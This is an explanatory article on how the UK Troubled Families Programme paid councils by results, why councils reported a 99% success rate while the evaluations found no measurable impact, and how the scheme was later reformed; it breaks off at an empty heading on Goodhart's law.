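# The UK Troubled Families Programme as a case of payment-by-results gaming

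## What the programme was and how councils were paid

The Troubled Families Programme was a British government scheme that paid English councils to work with households facing several problems at once, such as truancy, youth crime and unemployment. At the end of its first phase, which ran from April 2012 to May 2015, councils reported that they had "turned around" 99% of the target number of families. In 2016 the official evaluation found no consistent evidence that the programme had any significant or systematic impact on its main aims.

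The two results are compatible because the first is a count of families that met written criteria and the second is an estimate of how much the programme itself changed. The large gap between them depends on the criteria and on what the government paid for.

### The pledge and the money

Prime Minister David Cameron's promise to turn around 120,000 families probably predates the August 2011 riots in English cities, with which accounts of the programme usually begin. *Programmes to help families facing multiple challenges* (2013), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, dates the promise to December 2010, though the office's later memorandum, *The Troubled Families programme* (2016), gives August 2011. At first the promise belonged to a pilot that let councils in 16 areas pool their budgets for families with complex needs. After the riots, according to Barnes and Ross's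 *The Problems with Troubled Families* (2021), the emphasis moved from the problems these families had to the problems they caused.

In October 2011 Louise Casey became head of the programme, inside the Department for Communities and Local Government (DCLG). That December Cameron, in his *Troubled families speech*, announced £448 million for it and offered to meet 40% of the cost if councils found the other 60%. He justified the spending with an estimate that the state spent £9 billion a year on troubled families, or £75,000 per family. The fact-checking charity Full Fact found in *Who are the 120,000 "problem families" and how much do they cost?* (2011) that £8 billion of this was extrapolated from estimates for a smaller group of 46,000 families.

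Of the £448 million, £51 million paid for a coordinator in each of the 152 upper-tier councils, and up to £400 million was for payments per family. DCLG encouraged councils to copy earlier family intervention projects but did not prescribe a method. In those projects, one key worker took on the whole household, gave practical help in the home and dealt with the other services on the family's behalf.

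DCLG did prescribe the outcome. Under payment by results, a provider receives all or part of its money when it records a defined outcome. DCLG had also considered a grant to the most deprived areas, and a national start-up payment backed by a publicity campaign. It preferred payment by results because it thought this would focus councils on outcomes and reassure the five other departments contributing money. The programme went from design to launch in no more than seven months, which left no time to pilot the payment scheme.

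### Where the 120,000 came from

Nobody had counted 120,000 troubled families. The number came from a 2007 analysis of the Families and Children Study, a survey of about 7,000 British families, using data from 2005 (some accounts say 2004). The analysts looked for seven disadvantages:

- no parent in work
- poor or overcrowded housing
- no parent with qualifications
- a mother with mental health problems
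- a parent with a long-standing illness or disability
- a low income
- inability to afford several items of food and clothing

About 2% of families had five or more. That made 140,000 families in Britain and 117,000 in England, which the government rounded up.

The sociologist Levitas (2012), in *There may be 'trouble' ahead*, called the result a "factoid" and argued that sampling error alone could put the true figure as high as 300,000. That margin is too wide, because she allowed three percentage points either way, which suits a sample of about a thousand. With 7,000 families, simple sampling error on a 2% share is about a third of a point, or some 20,000 families. Her main and much stronger objection is that the seven disadvantages describe poverty and ill health, and that none of them is crime, anti-social behaviour or truancy.

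Barnes and Ross reanalysed the same survey to see how much this mattered. Their sample held only 119 families with five or more disadvantages, and 13% of those came close to meeting the programme's entry rules, even on looser measures (half a day's truancy in a year was enough). About 2% of all families also met the approximate entry rules, so the headline number may have been roughly right, but for a largely different set of families.

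DCLG then divided the total among councils using an index of deprivation and an index of child well-being. Both indices describe areas, so they cannot show whether the same household has several problems. The National Audit Office thought the method reasonable given the data, but warned that funding might not match need. Cameron's speech gave estimates of 4,500 families for Birmingham and 1,115 for Sandwell. The shares that councils finally agreed added up to 117,910 families.

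A council's share was therefore notional, and it was both a target and a limit on what the council could claim. DCLG told councils to work with more families than their share, since some would not succeed. Earlier family intervention projects had reduced truancy in 52% of cases and crime in 45%, so councils could need many extra families.

### Getting in and getting out

Entry depended on three problems: crime or anti-social behaviour, children out of school, and an adult on out-of-work benefits. A family with all three joined automatically. If these families did not fill a council's share, the council could add families with two of the three problems that also met a local criterion, which had to concern high public cost or health. More than half of councils used domestic violence, substance misuse and mental health as local criteria.

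| Problem | To join | To count as "turned around" |
|---|---|---|
| Youth crime | A proven offence by someone under 18 in the last 12 months | Offending by minors in the family down by at least 33% in the last six months |
| Anti-social behaviour | An order, injunction, contract or housing-related action in the last 12 months | Down by 60% across the family in the last six months |
| School | A child with three or more fixed-term exclusions, or 15% or more unauthorised absence, over the last three terms; or permanently excluded, on no school roll, or in alternative provision after exclusion | Every child with fewer than three fixed-term exclusions and less than 15% unauthorised absence over the last three terms |
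| Work | An adult on out-of-work benefits | An adult off those benefits and in continuous work for 13 or 26 weeks, depending on the benefit |

A family counted as "turned around" if it met all the crime, anti-social behaviour and school tests that applied to it, or if one adult moved into continuous work. The job was enough even if the family had not met the other tests. Councils earned nothing for improvement on the local criterion.

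The tests for crime and anti-social behaviour required a proportional fall. The school test used the same absence threshold for entry and for the result, so any drop below it was enough. In an English school year of about 380 half-day sessions, 57 unauthorised absences qualified a family for the programme and 56 satisfied the attendance part of the result.

In an invented example, Karen Dale is a single mother on Income Support. Her son Liam, who is 14, has one proven offence from the past year and has missed 60 school sessions (15.8%) without permission. The family has all three problems, so it joins the programme. A key worker visits for some months. A year later, Liam has missed 54 sessions (14.2%) and has not offended again. No one in the family had a record of anti-social behaviour, so that test does not apply. The council can therefore report the Dales as turned around, although Karen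 is still out of work.

Liam's absences and offences are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of a goal that is hard to measure, here a more stable family life. The Department for Communities and Local Government (DCLG) defended its choice of proxies in *The first Troubled Families Programme 2012 to 2015* (2016), arguing that families were unlikely to achieve these outcomes unless someone had also dealt with problems such as debt, illness or domestic abuse. That is plausible for a child who goes from missing half the school year to missing almost none of it, but much less so for Liam, and the rules did not distinguish between the two.

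The official descriptions also made the tests sound harder than they were. Cameron had said councils would have to show that families had "completely stopped" anti-social behaviour, but the rules required only a 60% cut. In its launch notice, *Troubled families*, the Department for Communities and Local Government promised "more than 85 per cent attendance", but the test counted only unauthorised absence, so a child who was often away with permission could attend far less and still pass.

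### The tariff

A council could receive up to £4,000 for each family. Part of this was an attachment fee, which the council received for taking the family on, before any result. The rest depended on the outcome and made up a larger share of the total each year.

| | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment fee | £3,200 (80%) | £2,400 (60%) | £1,600 (40%) |
| Result: crime, anti-social behaviour and school | £700 | £1,400 | £2,100 |
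| Supplement: an adult makes "progress to work" | £100 | £200 | £300 |
| Or, result: continuous work | £800 | £1,600 | £2,400 |

At first-year rates, the council receives £3,200 when the Dales join and £700 when Liam meets the required standard. If Karen volunteers for the Work Programme, the government's main back-to-work scheme, the council receives another £100, bringing the total to the full £4,000. "Progress to work" alone was not enough for a family to count as "turned around".

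The high early fee was meant to cover set-up costs and enable councils to take on difficult families as well as easy ones. It also meant most of the money did not depend on results. Over the three years DCLG paid £253 million in attachment fees and £125 million for outcomes. In 2013 the National Audit Office asked councils how they were budgeting. Of the 81 that replied, 43 planned to spend only the attachment fee and seven were counting on the full amount.

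DCLG put the average cost of turning a family around at £10,000, so £4,000 corresponds to Cameron's 40%. It assumed a cost of £14,000 for families whose children had behavioural problems and £9,000 for the rest, but the tariff was the same for every family. The average also included 8,400 families already on earlier projects, at no further cost; without them it would have been nearly £11,000. DCLG could not compel councils to contribute the remaining £6,000, and it never established how much they contributed.

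### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Liam might have missed fewer sessions even without a key worker, perhaps because he changed friends or grew up a little. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same families without the programme. Recorded outcomes that would have occurred anyway are called deadweight. A funder that pays for deadweight gets no additional improvement for its money, even though the recorded improvement is real.

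DCLG paid for only five families in every six, and its explanation of this deduction changed. In its 2012 launch notice, DCLG said the government was already funding help for the remaining families through other programmes and did not want to pay twice for the same outcomes. Its figures support this explanation, since it expected employment schemes to turn around 15,000 of the 20,000 families left out and other departments to turn around the other 5,000. *The Troubled Families Programme (England)*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Bate and Bellis, 2019), also attributes the deduction to existing programmes. By 2016, DCLG was describing the deduction as a safeguard against paying for outcomes that "would have occurred naturally".

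Deadweight includes both families that another scheme would have turned around and families that would have improved with no scheme at all. The one-sixth allowed only for the first group, and DCLG had no estimate of the second. The National Audit Office found in 2013 that DCLG did not know what level of outcomes to expect without the programme, and had not assessed whether each council could have reached its target number of families anyway. DCLG replied that it had to weigh this risk against the social and financial cost of acting slowly.

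DCLG also argued that paying only 40% of the cost gave it "more than adequate cover" against deadweight. This has some merit. If 60% of the results it paid for at £4,000 were deadweight, each additional success would have cost central government £10,000, the full price it had assumed. With less deadweight, it would have paid less than that, leaving aside whatever councils spent. But the argument concerns only the price of a success, and can't be used to judge how many of the recorded successes were additional.

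Councils certified their own results. DCLG's guidance required councils to put each claim through internal audit, under the authority of the chief executive. DCLG made at least one spot check in every council over the three years, covering at least 10% of the claims in the round being checked. According to the National Audit Office, DCLG officials checked that the family had been eligible and that the result met the rules. Councils did not have to show that an improvement had lasted beyond the date of the claim. A file on the Dales would have passed if Liam's attendance and police records were accurate, whether or not the key worker had made any difference.

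## How councils reached a 99% success rate

By the end of May 2015 councils had claimed results for 116,654 families, or 98.9% of the 117,910 in their agreed shares. The National Audit Office broke the total down by the test each family had met.

| Outcome | Families | Share of target |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, anti-social behaviour and school result | 104,733 | 88.8% |
| Continuous work result | 11,921 | 10.1% |
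| No result claimed | 1,256 | 1.1% |

Reported success rates ranged only from 97.9% in the North West and South West to 100% in the North East. The share of the target met through the work result varied much more, from 6.5% in the South West to 14.5% in the South East, but regions with fewer job successes made up nearly all the difference through the other route.

The cap on claims accounts for some of this evenness. Councils could work with more families than they could claim for, and the 99% is a percentage of the results they were allowed to claim, so it mostly leaves out the families who did not improve. DCLG did not collect the number of extra families or the number of failures. The official evaluation, *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), reports that councils nationally had worked with 129,124 families by December 2014, about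 10% more than the target. As a share of those families, the success rate is at most 90%.

Officials did not dispute this. At a hearing in October 2016 (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016), Louise Casey told MPs that most areas should have been at 100%, because they should have been working with enough families to make all their claims. She doubted that councils had taken on "masses more". Melanie Dawes, the most senior civil servant at DCLG, said the department would not describe the programme by a percentage success rate.

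The evidence for over-recruitment is therefore strong, but over-recruitment can't fully explain the 99% success rate. Even a 90% success rate is far above what the earlier family intervention projects had achieved on truancy or crime.

### Problems that come and go

A child may truant for two terms and then go back to school, or a parent may find work, lose it and find it again. This natural movement in and out of trouble is called outcome churn. Councils could earn money from it because the payment rules let them claim as soon as a family's record was good enough, whatever had caused the change.

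Council staff told Day and colleagues that the set of eligible families kept changing. Some families had qualified on old records but no longer did by the time anyone contacted them, because someone had found a job or a child had returned to school without the programme's help. Others did not qualify in one round of screening but did in the next.

In a sample of 17,184 families, councils recorded 86% as having an adult on out-of-work benefits, but the figure in benefit records was 73% at about the time the families joined. Day and colleagues suggest that councils may have checked eligibility some time earlier, and that some adults had left benefits since. If that is right, about one in six of the families recorded as on benefits had stopped claiming before they joined. The share of families with a child whom social services classed as "in need" rose from 32% a year before joining to 41% a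 month before, which would fit with families tending to join at a difficult time. But most of the school and offending measures improved slightly over the same period, before any key worker had visited.

These figures show that churn existed, but not how often families would have met the payment tests without help. Day and colleagues think most of the recorded improvements may have happened without the programme, but they infer this from the lack of a measurable impact and did not measure churn directly.

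### An illustrative council with no effect

Churn alone could produce a high success rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unhelped family has a 35% chance of meeting the tests in any half-year, independently of the others. Its chance of failing in all of the next five half-years is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, so about 88% of such families would qualify at least once.

A council that has a quota of 1,000 and tracks 1,300 of these families can expect about 1,149 valid claims. It submits 1,000 of them and reports a 100% success rate without having changed anything.

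The result depends on the assumptions, and it is generous to assume that a family's outcomes in different half-years are independent. Families differ, and those who do well in one half-year are more likely to do well in the next. The last row of the table allows for this by giving half the families a good chance of success and half a poor one, while keeping the average at 35%.

| Chance of qualifying in each half-year | Qualify at least once in five | Expected valid claims from 1,300 families |
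|---|---|---|
| 35% | 88% | 1,149 |
| 25% | 76% | 992 |
| 15% | 56% | 723 |
| 60% for half the families, 10% for the rest | 70% | 910 |

The council needs fewer than 300 extra families. If it had the national surplus of about 10%, and each unhelped family had a 35% chance of qualifying in any half-year, it would expect 968 valid claims, or 97% of its quota. Churn and a modest surplus could therefore produce a score close to the real one, but it is unknown whether unhelped families qualified at about that rate.

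### Families who received little that was new

Day and colleagues found that in most of the councils they studied, existing services kept supporting some of the families much as before, which they called "(close to) 'business as usual'". These families might get some extra help, such as employment advice. The council tracked them alongside the others and claimed payments for them.

The evaluation's survey of families in ten areas is also good evidence that many families received little help. Of 220 families whom councils had placed in a less intensive group, 36% recalled no help in the past year with any of the matters on the survey's list, compared with 11% of families in the intensive group and 56% of families who had only just joined or were about to. People forget, and some may not have recognised a visit as part of a programme. The survey also does not show how many of the 116,654 successes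 came from families who received little help.

The rules allowed light support. DCLG's guidance offered councils three illustrative levels of service, which it called "intensive", "light" and "superlight". Many councils used the money they earned on easier families to pay for staff who worked with harder ones.

### Claims after the fact

Claiming for an improvement that had already happened is harder to defend. To find eligible families, councils matched school and youth crime records against benefit records, a process called a "data wash". Similar records could show that a family had since improved. From November 2014 the Department for Work and Pensions had an automated matching system that could identify families on benefits and confirm that an adult had left benefits for work.

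Day and colleagues report that in "rarer cases" councils short of their targets looked for families for whom other services had already achieved the required outcomes, as well as for families in need. Some of the families they found may never have been part of the original cohort. The programme can't have caused an improvement that came before the family joined.

The evidence comes from interviews in 20 case-study areas and with coordinators in 50 more. It is credible because council staff had little reason to invent such a practice, but Day and colleagues do not say how many councils or families were involved.

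Puffett (2014), in *Troubled Families programme on course to miss targets*, reported that councils had turned around 22,000 families by October 2013 and were behind schedule. About four-fifths of all successes came in the next 19 months. Councils had reasons to catch up. DCLG made it clear that it expected them to meet their targets, and only those that had turned around at least three-quarters of their families could enter phase two in April 2015. DCLG held back four councils for six months because they had not met this threshold.

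The late rush of claims is weak evidence of retrospective claiming, because most claims would have come late anyway. DCLG had expected results about 12 months after a family joined the programme, and the school test alone covered three terms.

### Signing families up early

The attachment fee halved over the three years, so a council earned more up front by taking families on quickly. Day and colleagues found that some councils set their intake in the first two years with this in mind. Some reported larger caseloads than they thought best, and some were still testing their approach when the first families arrived.

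Enrolling families early also raises a council's success rate. In the illustrative council, a family that joins with five half-years left has an 88% chance of qualifying at least once, compared with 58% for a family that joins with only two left.

DCLG wanted councils to move fast, and had asked them to identify about a third of their families in the first year and the majority in the second. They seem to have done roughly that. In October 2012 councils had committed to work with 41,835 families, or 35% of the total, by March 2013. Attachment fees totalled £253 million, an average of about £2,575 across five in every six families, which fits an intake of 35% in the first year, about half in the second and the remainder in the third. Day and colleagues call this behaviour "entirely consistent with the intended purpose of the framework". There is good evidence that fees influenced the timing,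 but the evidence that this harmed families is thinner and consists mainly of what staff said about their caseloads.

### What the spot checks could find

DCLG examined 2,367 claims over the three years and found 115 invalid, nearly 5%. It then asked the councils that had made these errors to review their other claims, and they found another 214 invalid claims. Councils had to repay any money received for invalid claims. Joe Tuke, the programme's director by the time of the hearing, gave MPs the example of a family in which one child had fallen just short of the attendance threshold.

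Mistakes of this kind make little difference to the headline. If 5% of all claims were invalid, the success rate would still be 94%.

A valid claim can still be deadweight, as one for the invented Dale family could have been, so checking every claim in the country would not have shown how much deadweight there was. Estimating it requires looking at how many similar families outside the programme improved. A pilot scheme on reoffending included such a comparison, and paid only if its results were significantly better than those of a comparable programme.

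In phase one, DCLG officials did not check whether a family had a named key worker or whether anyone had assessed the family as a whole. Those two checks would probably have exposed many retrospective claims.

### The £1.2 billion saving

In March 2015 the government said the programme had saved taxpayers an estimated £1.2 billion. The estimate was based on data from seven "exemplar" councils, which had added up what public services spent reacting to each family's problems in the 12 months before the programme and the 12 months after it. Average spending per family fell by £11,200, from £26,200. DCLG multiplied this saving by the 105,671 families then counted as successes.

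Five of the seven councils had supplied data on only a sample of their families, and those families may not have been typical. Staffordshire's reported saving of £48,724 per family also raised the average considerably. Five of the other six councils reported between £4,740 and £6,528. Using the median council's figure of £6,339 in the same multiplication gives about £670 million.

The larger problem is that the saving was gross. DCLG did not subtract the cost of the programme. At the £10,000 per family that DCLG had assumed, this would have been about £1.06 billion, nearly as much as the claimed saving. It also did not subtract savings that would have occurred anyway. Families tended to join when they were causing trouble, and therefore expense, so their costs would probably have fallen somewhat without any help.

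Dawes told the Public Accounts Committee that the figures were gross and that she did not want to over-claim for them. Tuke said the original report had set out the caveats. The committee still called the £1.2 billion an "overstatement", according to The MJ's *PAC*.

### Did councils game the scheme?

In findings published in December 2016, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, objected that DCLG had counted families as turned around on the basis of short-term outcomes. *No evidence 'misleading' Troubled Families Programme turned around lives* (Stone, 2016) reported the committee's warning that the claim to have turned these families around was misleading.

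The committee found that payment by results had led some councils to try to move families through quickly, "potentially at the expense of reduced quality of support", as quoted in Nursery World's *Success of troubled families programme over emphasised say MPs*. The committee urged the Department for Communities and Local Government to review the payment model. This was a hedged criticism of haste, not an accusation that councils made false claims.

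Jonathan Portes, an economist who co-wrote the official evaluation, called the programme a case study in "the manipulation and misrepresentation of statistics by politicians and civil servants" in a blog post that an MP read out at the hearing. He was criticising how central government had used the numbers. Casey replied that critics close to the evaluation had left out its caveats, especially that it could not rule out an effect.

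When asked whether the money might tempt councils, Tuke said there was "no evidence whatever" of anyone gaming the scheme. He also said that the checks had found no fraud, which is a different charge from gaming and needs different evidence.

The spot checks covered only about 2% of claims and found no fraud, meaning no claim for a result that the council knew had not happened. In the evaluation, councils recorded 93% of the 17,184 sampled families as meeting at least two of the three national entry criteria, but national records confirmed only 39%. Much of this gap has an innocent cause, since the police database does not record most of the anti-social behaviour that counted. Differences in the data explain the gap for schools less fully. The national data lacked some excluded children and those on no school roll, but it counted all absences, which should have brought in extra families.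 It still confirmed only 47%, against the councils' 78%. Day and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to differences in the data, but testing the councils' claims was outside their remit and they did not do so.

Gaming means changing behaviour or reporting to raise the measured result without serving its purpose, and it need not involve dishonesty. Searching the records for improvements that other services had achieved is one example, and Day and colleagues' interviews are evidence that some councils did this. Tuke's "no evidence whatever" is therefore too strong. There is little sign, however, that councils generally picked easy families. When the evaluators asked 142 councils in 2013 how they decided which families to help first, 34% said those with the greatest needs and 4% said those with the least.

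Dawes's main defence was that DCLG had managed the risk by paying only about 40% of the cost of working with a family. A council that spent £10,000 to earn £4,000 would have had no reason to take on families for the money. But £10,000 was an assumed average. For a family already receiving ordinary services, or one found in the records after it had improved, the extra cost could be close to nothing, and the payment would cover all of it. The defence therefore holds for intensive support but not for the practices that most resemble gaming.

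A council could be paid for churn without any misconduct. It could hire good key workers, take on its most difficult families first and never submit a retrospective claim, and still be paid mostly for improvements that would have happened anyway. It would report the same 100% as a council that had filled its quota from a database, so the score alone is not evidence against either.

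## What the evaluations found and how the scheme was changed

The main evidence on the programme's effects comes from a consortium that DCLG hired in January 2013, nine months after the launch. The research company Ecorys led it. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) analysed government records, and Bryson Purdon Social Research analysed a survey of families.

### How the researchers made the comparison

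*National Impact Study Report* (Bewley, George and colleagues, 2016), the NIESR part of the evaluation, used national records of benefits, employment, schooling and offending to follow 15,482 adults and 13,946 children for up to 18 months after they joined the programme. Fifty-six councils volunteered data covering about a quarter of all families on the programme. For comparison, the same councils supplied data on families who met at least two of the three national criteria but had not started by autumn 2014.

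At first the two groups were very different. A year before the start, 57% of programme families had an adult on out-of-work benefits, against 28% of comparison families. (The comparison families had no real start date, so the analysts gave each a random one.)

The analysts dealt with this by using propensity score matching. They built a statistical model that used a person's recorded history to estimate how likely they were to join the programme. They compared each participant with non-participants who had a similar estimated chance, giving most weight to the closest matches. If the model gave Karen Dale, the invented mother from earlier, a 70% chance of joining, they would compare her later benefit record with those of non-participants with scores near 70%. The estimated effect is the average difference across all participants.

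Matching made the groups very similar on most of what the records contained. It can't balance anything that nobody recorded.

Purdon and Bryson (2016), in *Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, surveyed families in ten council areas, comparing 495 who had joined the programme about nine months earlier with 314 who were about to join or had joined within the past two weeks. They matched the two groups on characteristics such as lone parenthood, work history and past domestic abuse. The survey covered matters that official records miss, such as debt and confidence. Each family took part only once, so the survey compares different families at different stages.

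### What they found

The figures below come from Day and colleagues, who brought the separate studies together. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, meaning one that would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if the programme had no effect.

| Outcome | Programme | Matched comparison | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on out-of-work benefits after 18 months | 45.3% | 45.3% | 0.0 |
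| Adults employed after 18 months | 40.7% | 43.6% | −2.9 |
| Children absent 15% or more of the time, three terms after joining | 20.3% | 21.2% | −0.9 |
| Adults cautioned or convicted, months 7 to 18 | 8.7% | 7.8% | +1.0 |
| Children in care after 12 months | 3.1% | 4.8% | −1.7* |
| Children "in need" after 12 months | 40.1% | 36.7% | +3.3* |
| Carers confident their worst problems were behind them (survey) | 68% | 52% | +17* |

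*Differences were calculated before rounding.*

The researchers could not detect any effect of the programme on benefits, work, truancy or adult crime. Families whom councils had placed in intensive support did no better. The consortium could not carry out the full cost-benefit analysis it had planned because it had no detectable effect to put a value on.

The overview by Day and colleagues lists child welfare among the outcomes with no consistent impact, but their tables contain two significant differences. One of these, the higher share of programme children in need, is probably an artefact. Even after matching, more programme children than comparison children had been in need beforehand, and the difference disappeared under methods that matched better on prior need.

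Day and colleagues had more confidence in the lower share of children in care. They suggest that some councils had chosen families whose children were at risk of going into care, to prevent it. Bewley and colleagues were more sceptical, because none of their significant results seemed robust across different methods and they had tested several hundred hypotheses. In 300 independent tests of a programme with no effect, about 15 would come out significant by chance.

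The survey's clearest differences were in how carers felt. Those on the programme were more likely to feel in control (69% against 60%) and to say they were managing well financially (69% against 59%). But 79% of both groups had kept up with their bills. Purdon and Bryson thought the optimism might be an early sign of later changes.

The difference in how carers felt may instead reflect when they were interviewed. The comparison carers gave their interviews just as they were joining the programme. If families tended to join at a difficult time, many of these carers would have felt better nine months later even without the programme. That bias should also have made the programme look better on truancy and trouble with the police, but the survey found no significant difference in either.

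### How both results can be true

Councils counted gross outcomes, which include every family that met the tests. The evaluators estimated net outcomes, which leave out the deadweight:

*net effect = share of programme families who improved − share who would have improved anyway*

The attendance figures show how far apart the two can be. Three terms after joining, 79.7% of programme children were absent for less than 15% of the time. So were 78.8% of the comparison children. A scheme that paid for every child below that threshold would have recorded a success rate of about 80%, while the net effect was 0.9 points, too small to tell apart from zero. (The real payment test was different, so these are not the councils' own success rates.)

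The gap between the results councils claimed and those the evaluators measured is wider because families' outcomes changed over time. Councils could choose when to claim, while the evaluators looked at everyone after the same interval. A father who found work in month 6, kept it for 26 weeks and lost it in month 14 could have earned his council a payment, but he would be out of work in the evaluation's 18-month figures.

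### How well the finding holds up

The councils' data were poor. Some records were incomplete, so NIESR had to make assumptions about who belonged in which group, and it counted adults missing from employment records as not employed. Bewley and colleagues argued that such errors would not bias the results if they were equally common in both groups.

This is slightly too generous, because equal errors in both groups make a real effect look smaller. If a fifth of the working adults in each group were missing from the records, a true employment gain of five percentage points would look like four. But such errors would not hide a substantial gain completely.

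A harder problem is how councils chose families. Staff considered whether a family was in crisis and how well it could cope, but national records contain neither. The data can't rule out that councils picked families who were in a worse state than their records suggested. If they did, the comparison would make the programme look less effective than it was.

The evidence is weakest on school attendance and youth crime. NIESR could not match the groups well on the share of children absent 15% or more of the time, and its attendance results changed depending on which councils it included. For youth offending, too few children had a caution or conviction before joining the programme for NIESR to build a well-matched comparison group. National records had no reliable measure of anti-social behaviour.

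The evaluation is most reliable on work and benefits, but only about a tenth of the councils' claims were made under the work test. The survey covered some of the other outcomes and found no effect on school attendance, anti-social behaviour or trouble with the police, but it was small and relied on what families said.

Another objection was that the survey came too early. About 70% of the surveyed families were still on the programme at the time, and council staff said that things sometimes got worse in the first six months as families began to disclose their problems. Families who had finished reported fewer housing problems than those who had not (18% against 23%), but this comparison involved only 180 families, and those with less serious problems would tend to finish sooner.

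Day and colleagues accepted that benefits might appear later, but they would still have expected some positive trend by 18 months, especially in employment, where successful programmes usually show early effects. DCLG was also in a poor position to argue that 12 to 18 months was too soon, because it had declared families "turned around" based on six months' offending records and three terms of school attendance.

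The results are also averages, and NIESR could not estimate effects for individual councils, so improvements in some places may have offset harm in others. For benefit claims, though, the two would have to cancel exactly, with a five-point improvement among half the adults requiring an equal worsening among the rest. It seems more plausible that a few councils achieved something but their results were too diluted to detect.

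### The department's case

DCLG asked Anna Vignoles, an economist at Cambridge, to review NIESR's work. Melanie Dawes told the Public Accounts Committee that Vignoles's critical point was about how to word the findings. By Dawes's account, the data were too limited to support saying that the programme had had no impact, so the correct wording was that the evaluation could not prove an impact.

The distinction is sound, and Bewley and colleagues make it repeatedly in their summary, but it is a modest defence of a £448 million programme. Bridget Phillipson, an MP on the committee, remarked that neither version would show a great use of public money.

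Dawes went further and said that a control group had not been possible, but both research teams had built matched comparison groups, though imperfect ones. She also said that no other programme had attempted such an analysis. Day and colleagues name one that had used a comparison group, the earlier family intervention projects. The results for those projects were impressive, but project staff had recorded the outcomes themselves, and the samples were much smaller.

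Louise Casey preferred before-and-after figures. She told MPs that police call-outs had fallen by 77%, the risk of eviction by 61% and under-18 conceptions by 46%. With no comparison group, these figures, like the councils' claims, include any improvement that would have happened without the programme.

The Department for Communities and Local Government argued that troubled families were unlikely to meet the tests without extra help. The comparison children's attendance is also evidence against that argument, though the weak matching makes the evidence less convincing.

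DCLG also objected to the comparison group because some councils had begun to use whole-family methods in their ordinary services, so comparison families might have received similar help. Day and colleagues agreed that this could have hidden a small part of the effect, but they did not think the practice was widespread enough to explain why the two groups' outcomes were so similar. It also could not explain the lack of effect among intensive cases, where the programme still differed clearly from ordinary services.

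In the survey, 86% of families said their key worker had been helpful, and 76% said the key worker had made more difference than earlier help. This is good evidence that many families valued the service, but they could not know how they would have fared without it.

### The quarrel over publication

According to Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee, DCLG had first expected the evaluation in early 2014 and then in late 2015. The BBC obtained a leaked part of it in August 2016. DCLG published the 765 pages of reports on the evening of 17 October, less than 48 hours before its officials were due to give evidence. Hillier asked who had been suppressing the reports.

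Dawes said that nobody had. She said that interim findings in 2015 had revealed problems with the data, and that some of the work then had to be redone. Casey said that NIESR had accepted flawed data from three councils.

Bewley and colleagues left out three of the 59 councils with usable data because one of the national datasets had not been matched to those councils' records. They also repeated the main analysis without another council that had missing school data, and the results were still not significant.

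The hearing established that DCLG had challenged the analysis before publication and that ministers had chosen the release date, but not that anyone had suppressed the findings. Dawes conceded that "the vast majority of the work that was done was absolutely fine", and the published reports still contained the main result.

### Phase two

The Treasury had announced phase two in June 2013, little more than a year into phase one, so the evaluation could not have influenced the decision to expand. The new rules, which took effect nationally in April 2015, responded to some of the councils' complaints.

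| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Families | About 120,000 | A further 400,000 |
| Most a council could receive per family | £4,000 | £1,800 |
| Attachment fee | £3,200, falling to £1,600 | £1,000 |
| To join | Two or three national problems, with a local criterion for those with two | Any two of six problems, including domestic violence and poor health |
| To earn the result payment | National tests, or continuous work | Significant and sustained progress on all the family's problems, or continuous work |

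Each council now wrote its own plan defining what counted as progress. Unless an adult found lasting work, a council could no longer earn the result payment for better school attendance while ignoring violence at home. The smaller payment also gave councils less reason to pursue claims.

But councils now set the criteria for their own payments, and one council could define success differently from another. Day and colleagues warned that this lack of standardisation would make the national effect even harder to measure. Payment still did not depend on families doing better than a comparison group.

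At the 2016 hearing, Casey also said that the phrase "turned around" had worked at the time but that she would not use it in future. Joe Tuke said the department was exploring other ways of paying councils. Some councils later received their funding up front under an arrangement called Earned Autonomy.

The new evaluation was meant to follow families for longer, with new data every six months. The *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019), published by the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (formerly DCLG), reported a more encouraging result. In the programme group, 1.7% of children were in care, compared with 2.5% in the comparison group.

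That is eight fewer children in every 1,000, or about a third fewer. Phase one had shown a difference in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the estimate again depends on matching, so unrecorded differences between the families could explain some of it. Day and colleagues had cautioned that staying out of care is not always better for the child.

The 2019 result is not evidence for phase one's 99% figure, because it concerns different families under different rules. Phase one also paid councils nothing for keeping a child out of care.

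### Supporting Families and the end of payment by results

In March 2021 the government relaunched the programme as Supporting Families. Payment by results continued for most councils until 2024–25, when the Department for Education ended it after taking over the programme in April 2024. The programme's final annual report, the department's *Supporting Families* (2025), records that the department released all the remaining money after the second quarter of 2024–25, but gives no reason for the change.

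Councils continued to submit claims so that the department could monitor outcomes. They reported 104,761 successes in 2024–25, or 81% of the target. Individual scores ranged from 6% in Torbay to 100% in more than 50 areas.

Scores may have fallen short largely because the target was higher, rather than because money no longer depended on them. The target had risen by 24% in a year, and the number of successes almost equalled the previous year's target.

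The programme closed on 31 March 2025. In her foreword to the final report, the children's minister, Janet Daby, wrote that it had helped 858,179 families achieve "positive and sustained outcomes" since 2012. Like the 116,654 successes of phase one, this is a gross figure, which means it does not subtract families who would have improved without the programme.

The funding moved into broader grants. The *Children and Families Grant Determination 2025 to 2026* (2025) lists £253.5 million from Supporting Families among the sums it combined. The *Children, Families and Youth Grant Determination 2026 to 2027* (2026) sets out a ringfenced grant that supports several activities, including the successor programme, the Families First Partnership.

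Later research has added little about the effect on families. IFF Research's *Supporting Families Spend Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier evidence of fewer children in care and fewer custodial sentences for adults and children. IFF had hoped to measure the effect of an extra £200 million the programme received from 2022, but could not because councils' accounts did not separate the new money from the old. Some councils told IFF they had struggled to meet their payment-by-results targets.

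The Department for Education has commissioned a trial that may show more about what helps families. It tests whether training key workers in methods from family therapy improves families' outcomes. Some areas are using the methods now, while others form a comparison group and will receive the training later. The department expects the results in 2026–27.

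## What the case shows about Goodhart's law and specification gaming

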